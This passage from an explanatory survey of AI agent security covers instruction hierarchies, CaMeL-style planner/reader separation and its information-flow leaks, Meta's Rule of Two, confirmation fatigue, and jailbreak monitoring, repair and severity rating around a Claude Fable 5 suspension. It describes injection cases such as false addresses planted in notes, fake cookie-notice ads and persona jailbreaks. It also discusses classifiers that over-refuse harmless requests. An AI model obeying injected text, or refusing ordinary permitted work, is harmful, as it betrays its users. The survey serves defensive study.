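Developers can train a model to give instructions different weight depending on where they come from. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed such a ranking at OpenAI. The system message comes first, then the user's messages, then the output of tools, which includes web pages and files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use a newer version with a separate level for the application's developer, between the system message and the user. They define it with sets. *B*<sub>0</sub>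 contains all possible responses, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> contains the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, counting down from the top. At each level

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if the two sets overlap, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> if they don't

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-priority one. If the system message forbids emailing payroll data, the order in the notes conflicts with that rule, so the model should ignore the order.

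The false address, by contrast, doesn't conflict with any higher instruction, because none states what Priya's address is. Nor does a line in the notes that asks the assistant to copy in a second person, so on a literal reading the model should obey it. Wallace and colleagues avoided that problem by deciding that the model should ignore every instruction in a web page or other tool output, but this would also prevent it from following the setup guide.

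Wallace and colleagues taught the model to rank instructions using two kinds of example. When instructions were compatible, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, robustness rose by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused more harmless prompts that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected powerful attacks to keep working.

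Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 Mini against an attacker model that writes a low-priority message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and revises it within a fixed budget. The tasks are easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, so that a short program can grade the answers and a failure reflects the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. Some tasks penalise needless refusals. Leaving those tasks out raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered the average score on tests for needless refusal from 95.0% to 83.1%.

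In one test, 127 paid participants attacked the model. They could refine their attacks and earned bounties for successful ones. In one version, a second copy of the model checked each answer for violations.

| System | Tasks attacked | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

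This is better evidence than most defences have, because the attackers adapted and tried harder against the trained model. But the tasks were of the same types as in training, and few resemble an agent working with someone's files. On prompt injection, the model's score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test and from 88% to 91% on a public one. The internal test is static, and GPT-5 Mini had already passed a static test that did little to predict how it would fare against Nasr and colleagues' search. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept climbing, though more slowly with the monitor in place. The training also made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

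Later work has added levels to the instruction hierarchy and used new kinds of training data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels and penalises violations near the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates its training examples by running two competing text-processing instructions as programs.

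*IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested 32 models and found that they kept to the topics and viewpoints set by the system message in 93.8% of cases, even when users asked them not to. They did much worse at protecting the user's own task, averaging 66.7% for reporting source material accurately and completely and 66.6% for keeping to the user's objective and required steps.

The ranking also depends on software outside the model to label each piece of text with the right source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged labels will give more weight to an attacker's text if that text gets one. Correct labelling therefore matters more as this training improves. Attackers have already forged the formatting that marks privileged messages.

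### Planning before reading

If the model can't reliably separate instructions from data, the surrounding program can do some of the separating. In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed using two models, one that uses tools and one that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds on this idea. It has four parts:

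1. A planner, which is a language model, reads only the employee's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, a second language model reads them. This reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and passes the tags on to anything computed from it. Before each action, it checks the tags against a policy that people have written in advance.

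For the employee's request, the planner might write:

```
notes = read_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Priya's email address?", notes)
send_email(to=address, attachment="budget")
```

This design works much like a parameterised query. The planner writes the command before the notes are read, and the notes can only supply a missing value.

Suppose the policy for sending email requires the recipient's address to come from the employee or the firm's directory, and the interpreter prompts the employee if it comes from anywhere else. The outcomes then differ as follows.

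| What the notes contain | Plain agent | CaMeL without the policy | CaMeL with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's real address | Sends Priya the budget | Sends Priya the budget | Asks the employee before sending |
| An order to email the payroll file | May send the payroll file | Has no step that opens the payroll file | Has no step that opens the payroll file |
| A false address for Priya | Sends the attacker the budget | Sends the attacker the budget | Asks the employee before sending |

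In the plain agent, one model reads the notes and also decides what to do next, so the payroll order can change its decision. In CaMeL, the order reaches only the model that reads the notes, which might obey it but cannot open or send files. The program's structure lets the false address through, because the employee asked for an address to be looked up in the notes, so only the policy stops it. But the policy also interrupts the task when the address is genuine, because both addresses come from the same file and carry the same tag.

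### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter works correctly and the employee's request is genuine, text in the notes cannot add an action to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches this result in a formal model of agents with a separate planner and reader. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this property control flow integrity. The planner alone fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. This holds even if the attacker completely controls the reader, so it doesn't depend on how well that model was trained.

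Several risks fall outside the guarantee. The attacker can still change the values that the reader returns, and protection against that depends on how good the policies are. If the employee asks for a summary of the notes, the reader can return a false one, and the plan's structure will not reveal it. An employee who pastes an attacker's text into the request gives it directly to the planner.

An attacker may also be able to choose between actions already in the plan. Suppose the program sends the budget to the whole firm if the notes record that the board approved it, and otherwise only to Priya. Both sets of recipients come from the employee and carry trusted tags, but whoever edits the notes decides which set receives the file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that track only data can't protect every such plan. CaMeL's strict mode also tags whatever depends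 on a condition, which should prevent this attack.

The tracking itself can have flaws. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several in CaMeL. In a simplified example of one, a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the variable keeps its public tag even though its value now reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks tags, so each restart can reveal one bit of a secret, and many restarts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text made the value count as trusted.

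An attacker who controls only the meeting notes can't write a program that exploits the skipped change, so that hole matters most if the planner happens to write such a program or is compromised. The insertion error is more worrying because ordinary programs insert values into text all the time. Garby and colleagues built a replacement interpreter and gave computer-checked proofs that its tracking has no such holes. The proofs assume that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

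Policies can also be too narrow to express what a firm wants. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL offers no natural way to state requirements on a whole run, in particular that something must eventually happen. For example, a firm might want the assistant to always delete a temporary copy of the budget when it finishes.

### The cost in completed tasks

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all injections on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested it independently. They ran CaMeL on the benchmark's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two language models, then repeated the tasks with nine attacks on each.

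| CaMeL setup | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 runs |
| With policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 runs |

Both rows keep the planner and the reader separate, so the table shows how much the policy checks reduce task completion, but not how much the separation does. With only 16 different tasks, the completion rates have margins of error of more than 20 percentage points, but a drop of similar size occurred in another test. On AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks, a related system called TypeGuard fell from 15 completed tasks to 8 when its developers switched on their policies, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

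The separation stopped most of the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. The policies stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, but they had serious drawbacks. The table probably understates the policies' value, because it covers only the benchmark's standard attacks. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would falsify values, as with Priya's address, instead of trying to add actions.

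Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planner approve a specific untrusted value before any model reads it. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the tasks on GPT-5.2, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori would have the same problem with the meeting notes. If the planner approves whatever address the notes give for Priya, Randori no longer needs confirmation when the address is correct, but it also accepts a false one.

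Planning in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo contained 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on average. Their plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, needed 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. These plans were longer because the planner can't see the screen and has to prepare for everything that might be on it.

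This design reportedly keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protected agent solved 62 of the 109 tasks that the undefended agent had apparently solved, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts worked. With one attempt, it solved 31, or 28%. The undefended agent was limited to 15 steps per task, and it does considerably better with 50. However, success depended mainly on the planner's quality, so better language models should narrow the gap.

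Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can still misdirect the agent. Their plans include a routine for dismissing cookie notices, since many websites show them. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it and land on the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped some of these attacks, as did asking a second model, but neither was reliable. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because no one can tell what a click will do from its position on the screen alone.

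### Simpler patterns

Many products don't need a general-purpose assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs for narrower agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the agent loses |
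|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the data | Any request the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything | Change the details, such as the text of an email | Steps that depend on what it finds |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified | Tasks that don't divide into separate pieces |
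| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads and returns values that the first can't see | Falsify those values | A planner that can react to what a document contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify values | Much the same as the dual LLM |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Distort the first step, such as a database query | Answers that reflect the details of the request |

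In the meeting notes example, an action selector could offer "email a file to a person in the directory". Nothing in the notes could affect that action, but it couldn't reach Priya if her address appears only in the notes. A plan-then-execute assistant would behave like CaMeL without its policies, so it would send the file to the false address.

Restricting the form of an answer can remove most of the remaining risk if the task allows it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent should never read outside documentation directly. A second model would convert it into a strict description of the available functions, for example one that limits names to 30 characters. This would probably remove any injection, but it would also remove the explanations and worked examples that programmers rely on. Restricting the format would not help Priya, because a false email address can be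 as well formed as a true one.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb that needs no new interpreter. Until researchers can reliably detect injections, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy content
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

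The office assistant has all three properties, since it reads notes that outsiders can edit, opens the firm's files and sends email. Under Meta's rule, the firm has to supervise it or remove one of them. If the assistant reads only notes written by trusted colleagues, it can't help after a meeting with outsiders. If it has no access to private files, it can't send the budget. If it can email only approved recipients, it still works well for colleagues but can't email new contacts.

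The Rule of Two is easy to apply because it covers the whole session, but this also makes it coarse. CaMeL can let a program read the notes and then email the budget to an address the employee typed, because the tags show that nothing in the notes affected the recipient. The Rule of Two would treat that session as unsafe. Meta allows some switching within a session, so an agent could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta also warns that an agent that satisfies the rule can still produce misinformation or make ordinary mistakes.

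### Least privilege and confirmation

Least privilege, an older principle of computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. If the assistant can open the budget but no other file, the payroll order fails even when the model obeys it. The false address still works, so the principle limits the loss but doesn't prevent the deception. The main burden is administrative, because someone has to decide in advance which files and tools each task needs. An agent with narrow access will also sometimes stop halfway through a task.

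David C describes a stricter version, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes someone's text temporarily has only that person's privileges. While the assistant reads notes that an outsider can edit, it could do only what the outsider is allowed to do. This would stop both attacks on the employee, but it would also prevent the model from sending the budget, so a developer would need something like CaMeL's separate planner to complete the task.

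Most of these designs ask the user for approval as a last resort. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and Meta says its own rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Neither estimates how often this happens, but a hypothetical example shows why it would. If an assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is malicious, the user approves harmless requests for 100 working days, on average, before an attack appears.

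Even an attentive employee who is asked to approve an agent's actions may be unable to tell a good request from a bad one. If the agent asked whether to send the budget to an unfamiliar address, the employee would probably check the notes and find the same false address there. Attackers can also hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on screen. A deceived coding agent can avoid asking for approval at all by naming a malicious package in its code and leaving the programmer to install it.

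A confirmation request is more useful when it is rare and contains the relevant facts. With CaMeL's tags, the interpreter can show the user that the address came from the meeting notes, which people outside the firm can edit. The interface also matters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing an email is a fairly low burden on a desktop screen but could be much harder through a voice assistant.

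### Browser and coding agents

Google and OpenAI have used training to harden Gemini and the Atlas browser against injections, but they don't rely on the model alone to set limits. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), OpenAI told companies that a valid login may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. It asked security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, which applies least privilege to actions as well as accounts.

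Meta illustrates the Rule of Two with hypothetical products. A web research agent would run in an isolated browser where the user isn't logged in to anything, so it could visit any site but couldn't use the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems would read only material from known authors, so it could work quickly without constant approvals but couldn't read most of the web.

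### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents for open-ended work, where the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

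How much this rules out depends on the task. For email assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text, so planning in advance rules out little. But one of their examples is a request to answer an email with whatever information its sender wants. A planner can prepare the steps for that (read the email, search the archive, write a reply), but the email itself determines what the assistant searches for and reveals. Foerster and colleagues found that desktop tasks depended less on observing the screen live than they had expected, because a good planner could anticipate most of what it would show.

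Some of the difficulty is just missing documentation. A planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that this worked reasonably well only after the researchers described the format of each tool's output. They consider this a small task that a developer does once.

Letting the planner revise its plan as it goes does not necessarily help. FIDES, a Microsoft system, calls its planner before every action but hides the contents of untrusted text from the planner. In Foerster and colleagues' tests on 60 desktop tasks, a version based on FIDES solved 67% within five attempts, and one based on CaMeL solved 65%. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

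The hardest case is a request that lets a document decide what the assistant does. If the employee tells the assistant to do whatever the action items in the notes require, no planner can list the actions without reading the notes. In Garby and colleagues' test, CaMeL's planner handled a task of this kind by writing a program that read each instruction in a file and called the matching tool. The program could do the task, but with the policy checks off it let through two attacks that the separation of planner and reader would normally have stopped. A safer assistant could show the employee the action items and plan only from the ones the employee approves, but this again depends on how carefully the employee reads.

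## Access limits, monitoring and repair after release

A well-designed agent can limit the damage from a successful injection, but once a chat model has explained to an attacker how to break into a computer system, no design can take the explanation back. A developer who accepts that some attacks will succeed therefore has to make them rare, notice them quickly and stop people from repeating them. Anthropic described roughly this strategy for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks.

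For a hosted model, which runs on computers that the developer controls, the work after release goes round in a loop:

1. Give the most dangerous abilities only to users the developer has vetted.
2. Keep a record of prompts and answers for a set time.
3. Search the records for successful attacks, and take reports from outsiders.
4. Block the accounts or the behaviour involved.
5. Retrain the safeguard on the new attack and on variations of it.
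6. Test the new safeguard against old and new attacks and on harmless requests, then return to the first step.

Finding a jailbreak sooner can prevent more harm than repairing it more thoroughly. In a made-up example, people use a jailbreak successfully 20 times a day. The developer finds it after ten days and takes four more to repair the safeguard, so the jailbreak works 280 times before the repair. If the repair blocks 99% of attempts, the jailbreak works about six more times over the next 30 days. Finding it after two days instead of ten would prevent 160 uses, while a repair that blocked 99.9% would prevent only about five. This calculation treats all uses as equally harmful, though, and for some dangers a single success is too many.

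### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

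On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a fuller account. Within days of the release, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5 and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the Commerce Department then issued the directive, which CNAS calls unprecedented. Anthropic says the government had given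 it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic replied the same day that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also objected to the process, arguing that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute, with transparent procedures and technical evidence. It warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak could in effect stop new releases by all the leading developers.

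Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides the evidence for the first point. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

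If those tests are right, the incident gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The tests show only what the technique had already produced, and an official deciding on 12 June had to consider what it might produce on harder targets. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest model. That is the right claim to make, but its post does not mention using the technique to look for harder vulnerabilities.

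The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic's post doesn't state what standard the new safeguards had to meet.

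### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also rests on the model's safeguard classifiers, which it deliberately set to block many requests that were probably harmless. It made this "safety margin" larger than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, dangerous ones score at least 0.8, and the developer blocks everything above 0.4. An attacker finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 0.2. A fairly innocent request at 0.5 now gets through, but a dangerous one at 0.8 falls only to 0.6 and stays blocked. If the threshold were 0.7, the same wording would let the dangerous request through. However, the lower threshold also makes the system refuse every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

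Anthropic uses this idea to sort jailbreaks by how far they reach. A minor jailbreak reaches only the margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classifies every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

This is open to dispute for Amazon's technique. In July, Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should block. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as "low-risk dual use", and many such requests should get through. It classes developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which the company expects to block, with no exception for exploits that other models can write. The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report fit the first category, but the demonstration code seems closer to the second. Haiku 4.5 can also write that code, so it is unlikely to be dangerous,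 but it suggests that the technique may have got slightly past the margin.

### The repair and its costs

To get Fable 5 back into service, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

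The fallback makes a false refusal less of a problem, because a programmer with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a weaker model, Opus 4.8. But blocked requests from attackers also go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests, although it may refuse. This makes some sense if the aim is to withhold only what the stronger model adds. The repair then does little to keep those particular vulnerabilities from an attacker, and its main value is in preventing the technique from being used to get anything worse.

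The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false positives. Users had complained before the suspension that the safeguards were too broad. If every reported jailbreak leads to a new blocked area and no one narrows the old ones, the model will gradually become less useful to the programmers and defenders it is meant to serve.

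The 99% figure also covers one known technique, so it is closer to a static test result than an adaptive one. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts it tried or whether anyone attacked the new classifier knowing how it worked. Later outside testing is somewhat reassuring, since FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 within the scope of its tests.

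### Different versions for different users

Some requests are impossible to judge from their wording. A security company with permission to break into a client's network needs the same help as a criminal without permission. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authority, and that Fable 5 will block such requests until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

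Anthropic's current approach is Mythos 5. It shares its weights with a second model, so Anthropic can adjust the safeguards for each group of users without training them separately. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities in that field.

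Restricted access lowers the number of people who could misuse a model and makes each of them easier to identify. It also lets the developer relax the classifiers for defenders, who would otherwise get most of the false refusals. But someone has to vet the applicants, and large, well-known organisations will find it easier to pass. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model as much as a bank does but have no security department to vouch for them. An attacker who steals a vetted user's login also gets the weaker safeguards, so these accounts need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

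In the June directive, the government restricted access by nationality. Anthropic had never needed to check its users' nationality and couldn't start doing so in an afternoon, so it had to switch the models off for American users as well. A developer can apply finer limits in an emergency only if it has already collected the necessary information about its users, which reduces their privacy.

### Records and reports

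Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5's customers for 30 days to analyse possible attacks, according to a summary of its June statement in LB.ua's *Компанія Anthropic заявила що уряд США зобовязав її закрити доступ іноземцям* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These records help the developer find attacks that a classifier can't catch as they happen. For example, someone who reads a month of a user's questions together might notice a mosaic attack, which spreads harmless-looking questions over separate conversations. When the developer learns of a new jailbreak, it can also search the records for others who have used it.

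Retention means that the developer holds a copy of whatever customers send, including private messages and confidential code, and a thief who broke into the developer's systems could take up to a month of it. A shorter period would reduce that risk but would also delete evidence of slow attacks sooner. With 30-day retention, a developer who learns of a jailbreak six weeks after its first use can no longer see how it began.

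Monitoring can also detect an attacker without stopping them. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to plan attacks. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, they set off safeguards on all four services, including refusals and account suspensions. They still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, and the agency judged the resulting plans largely viable.

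The agency accepts that it ran too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience, so the chatbots contributed less than the plans suggest. The tests are better evidence for a narrower point, that a suspension gains little time if the attacker can continue another way.

Outsiders find jailbreaks that the developer's own monitoring misses, as Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic responded by opening a programme on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws, so that people can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to begin temporary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It has also offered to notify the government of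 significant jailbreaks and to share the repaired safeguards for independent testing.

Bounty programmes depend on staff reading and reproducing every report, including the many that turn out to be minor, and on researchers trusting the company's response enough to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for such flaws, so he has relevant experience but also a stake in the issue. Anthropic's programme partly addresses the problem, for one model and one kind of danger.

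### Learning from a few examples

When someone reports a new attack, the developer may have only one or two examples of it. A classifier trained on those alone could learn to recognise little beyond their exact wording. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues tested a possible solution. They had a language model write many variations on each successful jailbreak, a step they call proliferation, and updated the defence with the results.

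Suppose a customer gets the murderer's name out of the bookshop's assistant by asking for a letter of apology in the murderer's voice. The shop's developer could have a language model generate similar requests for other documents, such as a diary entry, a wedding speech or a postcard from prison. A classifier trained on all of these is more likely to learn to recognise any request to write as the murderer, whatever the document.

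In one experiment, Peng and colleagues gave each defence a single successful jailbreak for each attack strategy. The best method fine-tuned a classifier on these jailbreaks and on variations of them written by a model. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without the variations, and about 1.3% of the time with the largest number tested. Using a more capable model to write the variations improved this method further. Without variations, adding protective text to the prompt worked better than the classifier, so the usefulness of retraining depends heavily on the quality and number of generated examples.

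*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a working product that covers the whole cycle of monitoring and repair. The system runs behind a deployed classifier and monitors the live traffic that the classifier screens. It looks for two kinds of failure: familiar harm in unfamiliar wording, and categories of harm that the classifier never learned. After the system confirms a failure, three AI agents prepare an updated classifier. Training starts from the current version, which also serves as a judge in filtering the training examples. This concentrates the update on cases near its current decision boundary.

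The experiments cover three jailbreak techniques and three neglected categories of harm, all of which surfaced while the system was in use. The paper comes with test sets for all six threats, since fixed benchmarks miss recent attacks. Six is a small sample, but these threats did arise after the classifier's original training.

Both approaches work only after a person or an automated system notices the attack. Developers will probably notice a jailbreak that spreads on a public forum, but they may never notice one that a criminal keeps private and uses sparingly. A developer can look for unknown attacks with its own automated attacker, as OpenAI does for its Atlas browser, but it will find only the kinds that this attacker can produce.

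Retraining also works less well when the new attack has little in common with the examples. For instance, the variations on the letter of apology would not prepare a classifier for a request in Base64. Even when the average is as low as 1.3%, a particular strategy may still work often. Sometimes the attack exploits an ability the model needs for ordinary work, such as following a long chain of definitions, so blocking it would block many legitimate users too. Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more severe if it has no near-term fix.

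New training can also weaken what a classifier learned before, so the developer has to repeat old tests after every update. None of this helps once a model's weights are public. The developer can release a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

### Rating a jailbreak

In June 2026 Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four criteria when it announced Fable 5's return and published a draft scale in July. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December, and it advises against relying on the ratings before then.

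The framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, the first two for severity and the last two for likelihood. The combined rating runs from low to critical. The table follows the description in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The table's last column applies the scores to Amazon's report on Fable 5. Those scores are the writer's own illustration, and neither the Forum nor Anthropic has endorsed them.

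| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | About what the model could do without safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by an expert | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 1 or 2 |
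| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

The capability gain score of 0 relies on Anthropic's tests with weaker models. The score for scope is above 0 because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities, but all of them belonged to one kind of work. The score for ease of deployment is close to a guess, because the public accounts describe the technique only as a way of prompting. As for ease of discovery, professional researchers found the technique within days of the release, but it was not public knowledge.

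Capability gain matters most because it sets a ceiling and a floor for the overall rating. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers already have can't rate highly, however easy it is to find and use, and one that gives them nearly the full power of an unprotected model can't rate low just because it is hard to find. On the scores above, the Fable 5 report would stay at the bottom of the scale. The Forum stresses that a 0 means only that the company should handle the jailbreak through its ordinary security work and usage policies, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

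A rater who believed that the same technique would find vulnerabilities no other model could find might give the report a 2 for capability gain, which would also raise the ceiling. The framework would therefore have left the argument open on 12 June, but it would have shown both sides how they could settle it by running the technique and the weaker models on the same set of difficult targets.

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's July draft, which works similarly, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated as severe. The same output would rate 0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

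This moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can make every company's ratings improve even when the public is in more danger. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, attackers can get the same help there, so jailbreaking any comparable model adds less to what they can do.

The four scores also don't measure how many people have already used the jailbreak, how long a repair would take or how many harmless requests the repair would block, all of which a developer or government needs to know. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise the final level when no quick fix exists or when several weaknesses combine, but never lower it. The Forum's framework covers only cyberattacks, so it offers no common scale for a jailbreak that yields help with biological or chemical weapons, or for an injection that makes an agent leak its user's files.

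## How the layers combine and how much each contributes

Leading hosted models now have several safeguards, including refusal training, classifiers, limits on their tools and monitoring of accounts. The combined strength of these safeguards depends on how many attacks each one misses and on whether they miss the same ones.

### Independent and shared failures

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

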